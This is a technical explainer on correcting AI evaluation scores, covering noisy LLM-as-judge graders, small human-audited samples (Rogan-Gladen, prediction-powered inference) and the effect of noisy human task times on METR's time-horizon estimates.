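If graders' errors aren't independent, adding more graders doesn't help on its own. Chen and colleagues prove that if the errors can be related in any way, every true rate from 0 to 100% fits any set of verdicts, whether they come from one grader or a hundred. The verdicts might have nothing to do with the truth, for instance if all the graders respond only to a text's length. Assuming that harmful responses get at least as many flags as harmless ones doesn't narrow the range, because both could still get equally many.

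Limits on the error rates do narrow it. Suppose evaluators know that a grader's sensitivity is at least a and its false-positive rate is at most c. The grader catches at least a share a of the harmful responses, so ap can't exceed the reported rate q. And q can't exceed p + c(1 − p), which is what the grader would report if it caught every harmful response and made as many false alarms as allowed. Rearranging gives

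(q − c)/(1 − c) ≤ p ≤ q/a

with the lower limit raised to 0 and the upper limit cut to 1 where necessary. For the grader at the start of this section, with a reported rate of 6.7%, a sensitivity of at least 90% and a false-positive rate of at most 5%, the true rate lies between 1.8% and 7.4%. After the developer's fix, the reported rate of 5.85% gives a range from 0.9% to 6.5%. The two ranges overlap almost entirely, so these limits alone can't establish that the fix worked.

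With several graders, the true rate must lie within every grader's range. For the toxicity data, using the measured error rates as limits, the results are:

| Verdicts used | Lowest toxic rate | Highest toxic rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-2 | 15.6% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 39.1% | 73.0% |
| GPT-4 | 49.7% | 70.7% |
| All three, graders identified | 49.7% | 70.7% |
| All three, only the number of flags recorded | 34.8% | 73.1% |

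All the ranges contain the true 65.0%. GPT-4's verdicts alone determine both limits, so adding the weaker graders doesn't narrow the range. Recording only how many graders flagged each response nearly doubles the range's width, because the analyst can no longer tell GPT-4's flags from Claude-2's. Evaluators should therefore store each grader's individual verdicts.

When one judge grades each item several times, the full distribution of flags per item can narrow the possible range of the true rate more than the average number of flags does. Chen and colleagues simulated five verdicts per item with a true rate of 65%, and assumed that the judge was right at least 70% of the time on average for both kinds of item. The average alone gave a range of 38.3% to 81.2%, and the full distribution narrowed it to 47.9% to 78.4%. Unlike the beta-binomial model, this calculation requires no assumption about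 how verdicts on the same item are related.

A grader's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, also gives a lower bound on the true rate. If at least 90% of the responses a grader flags are harmful, the true rate must be at least 0.9 times the reported rate. In the toxicity data, 92% of GPT-4's flags were correct, so at least 51.7% of the responses were toxic. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects attack success rates by the same multiplication. Its corrected figures are closer to lower limits than to estimates, because the judge may have missed other successes.

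The limits on error rates have to come from outside the verdicts, usually from human labels on some of the responses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates a judge's sensitivity as its rate of agreement with people on the items people marked positive, and its specificity as the same rate on the items they marked negative. These estimates have sampling error. When Chen and colleagues replaced the measured error rates with cautious confidence limits, the range for the toxic rate widened from 49.7%–70.7% to 46.8%–74.4%. The labeled responses must also be the same kind of output as the responses in the evaluation, because a limit measured on one model's ordinary answers may not hold for another model under attack.

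## Correcting scores with a small audited sample

Human labels can put limits on a grader's error rates. If evaluators randomly choose which outputs people label, they can also use the labels to estimate the true rate without assuming anything about how the grader errs. These randomly chosen outputs are called an *audited sample*.

This correction doesn't require a noise model. The audited outputs are chosen at random, regardless of their content, so the grader's average error on them is an unbiased estimate of its average error on all the outputs. This is true even if the errors mostly go in one direction, cluster on one topic or recur every time the grader scores the same response again. However, the audit labels have to be correct, and the audited outputs have to come from the same pool as the rest.

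### Two corrections

Rogan and Gladen published the older correction in 1978, for medical screening tests. It solves the formula for the reported rate, q = f + (s − f)p, for the true rate:

p = (q − f)/(s − f)

Suppose a grader flags 6.7% of 10,000 outputs, and people label another 200 drawn at random from the same pool. They find 5 harmful outputs, of which the grader flagged 4. The grader also flagged 10 of the 195 harmless ones. The evaluators then proceed as follows:

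1. Estimate the sensitivity, s, as 4/5 = 80%.
2. Estimate the false-positive rate, f, as 10/195 = 5.1%.
3. Compute the corrected rate, (6.7 − 5.1)/(80 − 5.1), which is 2.1%.

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't use the two error rates. It adds the average audited error to the grader's average score:

corrected rate = grader's rate + average of (trusted label − grader's verdict) in the audited sample

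People called 2.5% of the audited outputs harmful, and the grader flagged 7.0% of them. The average correction is therefore −4.5 points, and the corrected rate is 6.7 − 4.5 = 2.2%. The same formula works for ratings on any numerical scale.

A tuned version, called PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the grader only for an adjustment:

corrected rate = human rate in the audited sample + λ × (grader's rate elsewhere − grader's rate in the audited sample)

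Setting λ = 1 gives the plain method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the grader. The best λ is the covariance between labels and verdicts divided by the variance of the verdicts, times n/(n + m) for n unaudited and m audited outputs. In the example, λ is about 0.27. The audited sample happened to contain slightly more flagged outputs than the rest of the pool, so the estimate falls from 2.5% to 2.4%.

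### Reusing the labels for another model

Rogan and Gladen's correction assumes that the grader has the same sensitivity and false-positive rate on the audited outputs as on the evaluated ones, while plain prediction-powered inference assumes that the grader's average error is the same on both. A random audit of the evaluated outputs satisfies both assumptions, but an old audit of another model may satisfy only the first.

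For example, a grader with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate overstates a true rate of 2% by 4.7 points. On a model with a true rate of 20%, the same grader reports 22%. Rogan and Gladen's formula corrects this to 20%, but subtracting the earlier error of 4.7 points gives 17.3%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a simulation of this problem in which the true rate is 50% in the evaluated outputs and ranges from 25% to 75% in the audited ones. Of the five estimators it compares, only Rogan and Gladen's stayed unbiased throughout.

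*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) draws the same distinction. Labels for Rogan and Gladen's method can be used for several models if the judge's error rates don't change, while labels for PPI++ can be used for only one. The paper also warns that Rogan and Gladen's correction becomes unstable when s − f is small, because the formula divides by it.

### Which correction is more precise

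Let m₀ and m₁ be the numbers of audited harmless and harmful outputs. For large samples, the variance of Rogan and Gladen's estimate is

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² s(1 − s)/m₁]/(s − f)²

The first term comes from the grader's verdicts, and more verdicts can make it as small as the evaluators like. The other two come from the audit, and only more labels reduce them. For plain prediction-powered inference the variance is

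q(1 − q)/n + [share of wrong verdicts − (q − p)²]/m

and for the tuned version, with ρ as the correlation between verdicts and labels, it is

[p(1 − p)/m] × [1 − ρ² n/(n + m)]

The first factor is the variance from using the human labels alone. A good grader reduces this variance, while a useless one leaves it unchanged. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for large samples, the tuned version is at least as precise as the plain one, and that the plain one is more precise than Rogan and Gladen's for any imperfect grader that does better than chance. For pass/fail verdicts, no standard estimator can be more precise than the tuned version without further assumptions.

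With the same grader, 10,000 verdicts and a random audit of 200 outputs, the formulas give these standard errors in percentage points:

| True rate | Human labels alone | Rogan and Gladen | Plain prediction-powered | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.99 | 1.85 | 1.58 | 0.87 |
| 20% | 2.83 | 2.03 | 1.78 | 1.65 |
| 50% | 3.54 | 2.26 | 1.99 | 1.90 |

When 2% of outputs are harmful, evaluators would do better to discard the 10,000 verdicts than to apply either of the first two corrections, because false alarms on the other 98% vary more from sample to sample than the true failures do. Even the tuned version adds only as much precision as about 57 extra labels would.

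A weak grader adds little to the audit, whatever the true rate. Chen, Lu and colleagues tested the methods on Chatbot Arena matches between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using 10% of the human votes as the audit. In some cases, the uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true win rate. Rogan and Gladen's intervals always contained it, but they were 76 to 96 points wide out of a possible 100. The tuned intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and had about the right coverage. But each audit contained only 41 to 49 votes, and the textbook interval from that many votes alone is about 23 to 26 points wide. The two judges therefore seem to have added nothing, which is plausible because their values of s − f were between 0.14 and 0.46.

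In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge one another's answers on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Even under ideal conditions, Rogan and Gladen's method would have needed fewer labels than labelling a random sample in only 6 of the 56 pairings. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, it would not have needed fewer in any pairing. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it as the judge would have required four times as many labels as random sampling. This can happen because, when most answers are correct, a judge can score well by accepting nearly everything, which leaves s − f small.

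This result is stronger evidence against Rogan and Gladen's correction than against automated judges. With enough labels to estimate λ well, the tuned version should need no more labels than direct labelling in any of the 56 pairings, though the money saved on labels might not cover the cost of running the judge.

### Auditing rare failures

Rogan and Gladen's formula, applied to the reported rate of 6.7% with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, gives a corrected rate of (6.7 − 5)/(90 − 5) = 2%. If the false-positive rate is estimated from 200 audited harmless outputs, its standard error is 1.5 points. The variance formula multiplies this by 0.98 and divides it by 0.85, so this source alone gives the corrected rate a standard error of about 1.8 points. About 13% of such audits would find at least 14 false positives instead of the expected 10, which would make the corrected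 rate negative.

In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a language model judged whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For the MovieLens film catalogue, the judge's rate of wrongly accepting titles was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

Reducing the standard error from 1.8 points to 0.5 would take about 2,500 audited harmless outputs. Using a stricter grader often takes less work. If the false-positive rate were 0.5% instead of 5%, 200 labels would bring the standard error down to just over half a point. Error in the sensitivity estimate hardly matters here, because the formula multiplies it by the true rate. Even an estimate based on only 20 harmful outputs would contribute less than 0.2 points to the standard error.

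Auditing 100 harmful and 100 harmless outputs raises the standard error to 2.5 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes labelling about ten outputs of each kind first, then dividing the remaining labels according to the estimated error rates and the reported rate. For this grader, that means labelling roughly ten harmless outputs for each harmful one. Choi and colleagues point out that evaluators don't know which outputs are harmful until they are labelled, so reaching a chosen mix can require extra labels.

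Evaluators do know the grader's verdicts in advance, and they can use them to choose what to audit. In the example, about 27% of flagged outputs are harmful but only 0.2% of unflagged ones. The best split of 200 labels is about 82 flagged and 118 unflagged outputs. The estimate then weights each group by its true share of the pool:

0.067 × harmful share of flagged outputs + 0.933 × harmful share of unflagged outputs

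This estimate has a standard error of 0.52 points, a precision that would otherwise require about 570 labels. However, the usual confidence interval can be badly wrong, because more than three-quarters of such audits find no missed failures among the 118 unflagged outputs. Even when an audit finds none, up to 2.5% of unflagged outputs could be harmful (at 95% confidence), which would add 2.3 points to the overall rate. Auditing only flagged outputs provides no upper bound on the number of missed failures.

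Grouping outputs by the model's stated confidence can also help, even if that confidence is unreliable. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's MMLU-Pro answers grouped this way. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.5 points when each group received labels in proportion to its size, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Giving every group the same number of labels raised the error to 4.6 points, because most answers fell into one or two groups.

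### Limiting the grader's error rates

The tuned estimate is the best available without further assumptions, so a more precise one has to assume more or accept some bias. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, restrict the grader's possible error rates. Their *constrained maximum likelihood* method considers each combination of p, s and f and computes how probable it makes the data:

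- An audited output falls into one of four groups, with probabilities ps, p(1 − s), (1 − p)f and (1 − p)(1 − f).
- An unaudited output receives a flag with probability q = f + (s − f)p.

The method picks the most probable combination in which s and f both fall inside ranges computed from the audited labels. Each range is a 75% credible interval, meaning it contains the error rate with 75% probability if all rates were equally likely beforehand. With 10 false alarms among 195 harmless outputs, the range for f is roughly 3.8% to 7.5%.

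The restriction reduces variance but introduces bias if the true error rate lies outside the range. To study this, Shen and colleagues analyse a simpler case in which the analyst fixes s and f at single values. At a true failure rate of 2%, an error in f causes 49 times as much bias as an equal error in s. For the grader above, setting f one percentage point too low makes the estimated failure rate about one percentage point too high, and collecting more labels does not remove this bias.

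Shen and colleagues tested the method on AI evaluations. On one dataset a Llama model judged whether responses from Alpaca-7B were unsafe, and on another it checked a small model's classifications of toxic comments. The method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that don't group the outputs, roughly the same gain as adding a tenth more labels. A version that first grouped outputs by the judge's confidence lowered it by more than 30% on the safety data when labels were scarce. The models are old and small, and the theory doesn't cover ranges computed from the same labels that enter the likelihood. The method is therefore reasonable for improving an estimate from a few dozen labels, but a weak basis for a guaranteed safety limit.

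### Matching whole distributions

Evaluators sometimes need the full distribution of a score, such as how severe a model's harmful responses are. Farahi and Vashistha (2026), in *Don't Match the Noise*, extend the audit correction to this problem. They build on the *maximum mean discrepancy*, a distance between two distributions. It uses a function k that measures how similar two values are:

distance² = average k within the first sample + average k within the second − 2 × average k between the samples

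To find the latent distribution, an analyst adjusts a candidate distribution until its distance from the data is as small as possible. With noisy data, the best candidate would reproduce the noise as well. Farahi and Vashistha therefore correct each average that involves the noisy measurements. For the average within the data, the correction is

average k over all noisy pairs + average over audited pairs of (k for the true values − k for the noisy values)

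This step is the same as in prediction-powered inference, but applied to pairs. The noise can have any distribution and can depend on the latent value. Unlike deconvolution, the method doesn't divide by a characteristic function that is close to zero.

One experiment involved fitting a mixture of ten normal distributions to 2,000 simulated points. With normal noise, correction reduced the error from 0.029 to 0.025 with 200 audited points and to 0.012 with 400. Fitting to noise-free data gave an error of 0.0025. A rival method, which adds the audited errors to the candidate mixture's values before comparing them with the noisy data, had an error of about 0.023 regardless of audit size. With Laplace noise, the rival was more accurate until the audit reached 400 points. In a simpler test, using the audited points alone worked better once the noise was about as large as the spread of the latent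 values.

The experiments used simulated data and images of handwritten digits, not AI evaluations. The method would add nothing for pass/fail outcomes, since a single rate determines the whole distribution. It could suit severity ratings, with experts rating a few hundred responses and a language model rating thousands. The method makes no assumptions about the noise, but the distribution fitted in the density experiment still came from a parametric family.

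### When the trusted labels are wrong

All these corrections treat the audited labels as the truth. Suppose people miss 5% of harmful outputs and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones. At a true rate of 2%, they will call

0.95 × 2% + 0.01 × 98% = 2.9%

of outputs harmful. Prediction-powered inference converges on this 2.9% as the audit grows.

Choi and colleagues propose applying Rogan and Gladen's formula a second time, to correct for the human labellers' errors. Experts determine the correct label for a subset of the audited outputs, and the evaluators use it to estimate the labellers' sensitivity and false-positive rate. Here the second correction is (2.9 − 1)/(95 − 1), which gives the true rate of 2%. But it also adds uncertainty. If the labellers' false-positive rate of 1% is estimated from 200 harmless outputs that experts have checked, the uncertainty in that estimate alone gives the corrected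 rate a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. Collecting more ordinary labels can't reduce this error.

Without expert checks, evaluators again face the problems of grading without an answer key, even with several labels per output, because people can share mistakes too. Evaluators also need to know whether people and the grader make the same mistakes. If a persuasive but false answer misleads both, the grader looks more accurate than it is. Choi and colleagues' correction of the grader's error rates assumes that people and the grader don't share mistakes. They derive the correction mathematically but don't test it on noisy human labels.

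Labellers can also copy the grader's mistakes if they see its verdict. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form displayed the verdict, and a check for its influence on the labels had only a 35% chance of detecting a ten-point effect. Hiding the verdict takes no extra effort and removes this source of error.

### Error rates that do not carry over

A corrected score can be wrong if the grader's error rates were measured on a different model, but evaluators are tempted to measure them once and reuse them for every model because labels are expensive. The two models in the previous section are equally safe but have reported rates of 6.7% and 4.7%. Correcting both with the first model's error rates gives 2% for the first and −0.3% for the second.

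Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the general formula. If the grader has error rates s₀ and f₀ in the old audit and s and f on the new agent, the corrected rate is off by

[p(s − s₀) + (1 − p)(f − f₀)]/(s₀ − f₀)

For rare failures, nearly all of this comes from the false-positive rate. For common outcomes, the sensitivity s also matters, and it can fall sharply on long tasks. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a set of expert-labelled attempts by web agents. Three judges correctly marked 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of attempts, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. Agents that take more steps would therefore receive lower scores for the same success rate. Ameur and colleagues didn't rerun that analysis, and it doesn't establish that length itself caused the drop.

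Their remedy is to audit a random sample of each agent's own attempts, with known probabilities. A statistical model predicts each attempt's true label from the judge's verdict and features such as its length. The estimate is the average over all attempts of

prediction + (trusted label − prediction)/audit probability

where the second part is zero for unaudited attempts. If the audit probability is 10%, each audited error counts ten times, to stand in for the nine attempts that nobody checked. The result is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, provided that no prediction uses the attempt's own label. Evaluators can audit uncertain attempts more often, as long as every attempt has some chance of selection.

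In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, correcting every agent's score with the same pair of error rates from an old audit produced biases of up to 24.5 points and never ranked all the agents correctly in 250 trials. More labels from the old audit would not have helped, because the simulation already used its exact error rates. With random audits of each agent, the largest bias was below 0.3 points and the 95% intervals contained the true value 94% to 95% of the time.

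Evaluators could instead measure the judge's error rates separately for each type of attempt and reuse those rates. Ameur and colleagues tried this with 48 types, defined by length, kind of task and number of tool calls. With 600 labels, only 21% of the new agent's attempts belonged to types with enough labels, and the average error was 18.8 points. With 4,800 labels, the average error was still 7.7 points, compared with about 2 points from auditing a random 12% of the new agent's attempts. These results also come from simulations, and the method still needs to be tested on real agents with live judges.

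If the new agent can't be audited, evaluators can report a range. They correct the success rate for the types of attempt that the old audit covers, then calculate the overall rate twice, first assuming that all the other attempts failed and then that they all succeeded. In one of Ameur and colleagues' examples, the old audit didn't cover long attempts, which made up 20% of the total. The range ran from 44.5% to 64.5%, and the true success rate was 52.5%. Treating the long attempts like the short ones gave 43.1%, which is below the range.

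## Noisy task lengths in METR's time horizon estimates

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR introduced time horizons, which measure models against the time skilled people need for each task. Auditing the graders can't correct errors in these human times, because task lengths can be wrong even if the graders mark every attempt correctly.

### From task lengths to horizons

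The version of the test suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its public tracker, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a note by the statistician Alexander Barry, describe the procedure:

1. People attempt the tasks against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the ordinary mean on a logarithmic scale. If nobody attempted or completed a task, a researcher usually guesses its length, sometimes with an expert's help.
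2. Each model attempts each task about six to eight times.
3. METR fits a curve to each model's results, with t as the task length:

 P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

METR chooses the h and β that make the results most probable, and gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks. The 50% horizon is h, and the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

The slope β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is about 71 minutes when β is 0.6 and 3 hours when β is 1. In METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), Thomas Kwa points out that the curve has too few parameters to fit the 50% and 80% horizons separately. A model that improves on tasks it rarely solves can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon.

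METR computes its confidence intervals by resampling task families, tasks and attempts. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Resampling tasks captures some of the random error in task lengths, because each length has its own error, but it can't correct a bias that these errors cause in the fitted curve.

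### Why noise flattens the curve

Noise in a model's results makes a fitted curve less certain but doesn't tilt it. Noise in the predictor, here the task length, does tilt it. Let x be the logarithm of a task's true length and w = x + u the logarithm of its listed length, with noise u that is uncorrelated with x. If a result y falls along a straight line, y = a − βx, then a regression of y on the listed lengths has the slope

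Cov(y, w)/Var(w) = −β × Var(x)/(Var(x) + Var(u))

The last factor is the *attenuation factor*, R, which is the reliability of the listed lengths. It therefore lies between 0 and 1, and it depends on the variance of the noise but not on the shape of its distribution. If true lengths spread evenly on a log scale over a factor of 10,000 and the noise has a variance of 1.1 (in natural logarithms), R is 0.87. If they spread over a factor of only 100, with the same noise, R is 0.62.

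The flattened line still passes through the average length and the average result, so it pivots around that point. If the true line reaches some success level at x*, and m is the average log length, the fitted line reaches it at

m + (x* − m)/R

Horizons longer than the average task therefore come out too long, and shorter ones too short.

A logistic curve behaves in much the same way. Suppose true log lengths are normal, with a centre at one hour and a variance of 4, and the noise is normal with a variance of 1. R is then 0.8. For a model with a true β of 0.8, the curve of success against listed length gives:

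| | True horizon | Horizon from listed lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 8 hours | 13.5 hours |
| 80% success | 85 minutes | 74 minutes |

The 50% horizon follows the straight-line rule exactly in this case. The 80% horizon is also above the one-hour centre, so the pivot alone would raise it. But tasks with the same listed length have different true lengths, which pulls their average success rate towards 50%. This effect outweighs the pivot and lowers the 80% horizon.

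The tasks with the longest listed times include many overestimates. A model that solves a 6-hour task listed at 16 hours gets credit for a 16-hour task. This matters most for the strongest models. Kwa reports that adding random noise to the human times had little effect on the original paper's results, but the best models then had horizons of about an hour, much further from the suite's longest tasks than Opus 4.6's horizon is.

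### How noisy the lengths are

Barry estimated the noise from tasks that several people had completed. He modelled each person's time as the true length multiplied by log-normal noise, meaning that the logarithm of the noise is normally distributed. If one person takes 2 hours and another takes 6, their log times differ by 1.10, and half the squared difference, 0.60, estimates the noise variance. Barry's estimate was 0.78² = 0.61, so a threefold gap between two people is roughly typical. About 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of 3 of the true length. Averaging four successful attempts reduces the standard deviation from 0.78 to 0.39.

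To estimate the error in guessed lengths, he compared METR's guesses with the times it later measured for the same tasks, treating the measured times as the truth. The errors had a standard deviation of 1.05 on the natural log scale, which implies that about 80% of guesses fall within a factor of 4 of the measured time.

The true standard deviation for guesses could be lower or higher than 1.05. If 1.05 describes the whole gap between a guess and a measured time, it includes the noise in the measured time. The guesses' own standard deviation would then be about 0.89, assuming each task had two successful attempts. Barry recalled in a forum comment that someone had told him only about 60% of guesses for some of these tasks were within a factor of 3, which implies a standard deviation of 1.3 if the noise is log-normal. Only tasks that nobody completed depend on guesses, and these may also be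 harder to guess than the tasks people completed.

### Adding noise in order to remove it

Nobody can remove the errors from the listed lengths, but Barry could add more and watch what happened. This is the idea of *SIMEX*, short for simulation and extrapolation:

1. Choose an extra noise level λ. At λ = 1, the added noise has the same variance as the noise already present, so the total variance doubles.
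2. Multiply every task length by random noise of that size. Barry used a log variance of λ × 0.78²/n for tasks with n successful attempts and λ × 1.05² for guesses. He left the shortest tasks alone because METR had timed them differently and they barely affected the result.
3. Refit the success curve and record the horizon. Barry did this for 200 simulated data sets at each level.
4. Fit a trend to the ratio of the new horizon to the original one. He used exp(cλ), where c is a constant.
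5. Extend the trend back to λ = −1, where the total noise would be zero. The corrected horizon is the original one multiplied by exp(−c).

In the example above, the listed lengths give a 50% horizon of 13.5 hours. Doubling the noise variance raises the horizon to 22.6 hours, and tripling the variance raises it to 38 hours, a factor of 1.68 each time. Dividing 13.5 by 1.68 gives the true value of 8 hours. The exponential trend is exactly right in this example because all the distributions are normal and the analyst knows the size of the noise.

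For Claude Opus 4.6, Barry applied SIMEX to several kinds of curve:

| Curve | Corrected 50% horizon | Corrected 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve | 7 h 38 min (−36%) | 1 h 16 min (+9%) |
| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | 7 h 4 min (−37%) | 1 h 25 min (+11%) |
| Logistic, same slope for all models | 7 h 51 min (−6%) | 1 h 30 min (−6%) |
| Weibull survival curve | 6 h 49 min (−39%) | 1 h 14 min (+9%) |

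Each percentage is relative to the same curve's uncorrected estimate. Before correction, the four 50% horizons ranged from about 8 hours 20 minutes to 12 hours. Afterwards, they were within about an hour of each other. This agreement doesn't confirm the size of the correction, because all four use the same noise model.

Barry stresses how uncertain these figures are. At λ = 1, the simulated 50% horizons rose by 0% to 150%. He could not rule out a true reduction of up to 60% for frontier models, or an increase of up to 50% in their 80% horizons. For models before Claude Opus 4.5, the noise had little effect on the 50% horizon but consistently lowered the 80% horizon.

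Barry also tried a simpler check, capping every listed length at 8 hours. This lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15% and had less effect on older models and on 80% horizons. The cap is easier to explain than SIMEX, but it doesn't correct for noise. It leaves a 2-hour task listed at 6 hours unchanged, and it shortens tasks that really take 20 hours. Some models kept a 50% horizon above 8 hours, which Barry takes as a sign that wild overestimates of long tasks don't drive the results. This is weak evidence, because the capped data contain no task longer than 8 hours and any horizon above that is extrapolated from the logistic curve.

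Other problems besides noisy task lengths also flatten METR's curves. Until March 2026 the fitting procedure mistakenly penalised steep slopes, and removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Occasional failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curves. When Barry changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. Analysts can't simply add up the effects of several such corrections, because each one steepens the same curve.

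### What the correction takes for granted

SIMEX requires the size of the noise as an input. On Barry's trend for Opus 4.6, c changes in proportion to the noise variance. Multiplying all the noise variances by 0.89²/1.05² would give a corrected 50% horizon of about 8 hours 40 minutes, and multiplying them by 1.3²/1.05² would give about 6 hours.

The direction of the error matters even more. Barry's model assumes *classical* error, in which the listed length scatters around the true one. In *Berkson* error, the true length scatters around the listed one. Guessed lengths could have Berkson error, because if an expert is well calibrated, the true lengths of the tasks she lists at 16 hours average 16 hours on a log scale. The slope of a straight line is then unbiased and the 50% horizon needs no correction, although variation among tasks with the same listed length still lowers the 80% horizon.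 SIMEX would still reduce the 13.5 hours in the example to 8, because its simulation is the same for both kinds of error.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reanalyses the individual runs in METR's data and finds that classical error would inflate one of its estimates by 5.8% or 10.9%, depending on the noise level, while Berkson error would leave it unchanged. The two noise levels, 1.13 and 1.51, match Barry's 0.78 and 1.05 converted from natural logarithms to doublings, so they are not a second measurement of the noise.

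METR could test which kind of error its guesses have by comparing guesses with measured times on the tasks that have both. If the measured times rise one for one with the guesses on a log scale, the error is Berkson. If they rise by less, at least part of the error is classical. Most of the longest tasks have only guesses, so the result would affect most of the 36% correction.

The noise may also not be log-normal. Barry found that a log-normal fitted reasonably well, but a forum reanalysis of the individual human times in METR's public data found a long upper tail and many more extreme values than a log-normal would produce. The log times had an excess kurtosis of 8.2, compared with 0 for a normal distribution, and a heavy-tailed Student-t distribution predicted them better. For a straight line, this would not change the attenuation, which depends only on the variance, but it would make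 the variance harder to estimate, with a standard error roughly 2.3 times what normality implies. A few tasks with very wrong lengths could also bend the success curve near the end of the suite, which adding log-normal noise doesn't reproduce.

### Failed attempts and unmeasured tasks

METR leaves out failed human attempts when it estimates task lengths. Suppose two people finish a task in 3 and 4 hours, and three others give up after 8. The geometric mean of the successful times is about 3.5 hours, even though three of the five people needed more than 8. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives the example of a task that takes anywhere from 1 to 100 hours. If only successful attempts count, that task could be listed at about the same length as one that takes 1 to 10.

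Kwa explains that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. *Survival analysis* would treat a failure after 8 hours as evidence that the task takes that person longer than 8 hours, which would raise the listed lengths. It can account for people who stop for unrelated reasons if they would have taken about as long as those who continued. Its estimates will be wrong if people stopped because they lacked a skill that METR assumes its experts have.

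*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. This could cancel much of Barry's correction, which lowers the 50% horizon. Including uncertainty about the human times widened the confidence intervals by only 14%, but an error common to all the task lengths would have a much larger effect. If every length were wrong in the same direction by the typical difference in speed between two people, all the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3.

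Such common errors are likely. METR acknowledges on its tracker that its task lengths probably overstate how long an expert would take, because the people it hires have less context than someone doing the same work in their job. The lengths also depend on the type of average used, and Kwa estimates that arithmetic means would be about 25% higher than geometric means.

An error in task lengths has little effect on the growth rate if it is the same for every task, since it multiplies all the horizons by one factor. ErnestScribbler's doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. An error that grows or shrinks with task length could have a larger effect. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, their fast times would make long tasks look too short, and ErnestScribbler could not test for this. Kwa expects even such errors to have little effect on the long-run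 trend because the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000. He adds a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that errors in the long tasks could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) counts 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, but people had completed only 5 of them under timed conditions. The earlier suite had 14 such tasks, 6 of them with measured times, so the increase came entirely from tasks with estimated times. At least one pair of estimates looks wrong, because the task's contributor reports that METR listed the easy version at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

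METR has changed its measurements since Barry's note. In May 2026 it added a notice to its tracker that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time, and in June it did not treat any of its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol as robust. In November it published broader results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which includes an appendix on estimating difficulty and timing people. Newsroom America describes the lengths of the new, much longer tasks as estimates. Barry's noise figures come from the older suite, and there is no reason to assume they apply to the new tasks.

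A LessWrong thread, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, mentions the possibility of using AI judges, calibrated against human data, to estimate task lengths. This would be much cheaper than paying people to work for days. But if the human data cover mainly short tasks, the judges' errors on long tasks would be unknown and probably similar from task to task.

### Flexible curves keep the noise

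A non-parametric success curve doesn't assume that success follows a logistic shape, but it still assumes that the listed task lengths are correct. With unlimited data, it converges to the average success rate at each *listed* length, which is the true curve blurred by the noise in those lengths.

For example, suppose a model solves every task shorter than 4 hours and none longer. Suppose also that true lengths are evenly spread on a log scale, and that the listed lengths have log-normal noise with a standard deviation of 1.05. A perfect non-parametric fit would show a success rate of about 91% at a listed length of 1 hour, 75% at 2 hours, 25% at 8 hours and 9% at 16 hours. The 80% horizon would be about 1 hour 40 minutes instead of 4 hours. To recover the sharp drop, the analyst would have to undo the blurring. This is a form of deconvolution, and it converges just as slowly when the noise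 is normal.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced the straight-line relationship between log length and difficulty with a *monotone spline*, a smooth curve whose slope can change but whose direction never reverses. Kwa had recommended something similar but doubted that METR had enough tasks, and separate splines for each model had performed no better than the logistic curve in METR's tests. Nguyen and Fithian used a single spline for all 26 models. It was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in this range are about equally hard for AI. A rise in a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement in capability than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

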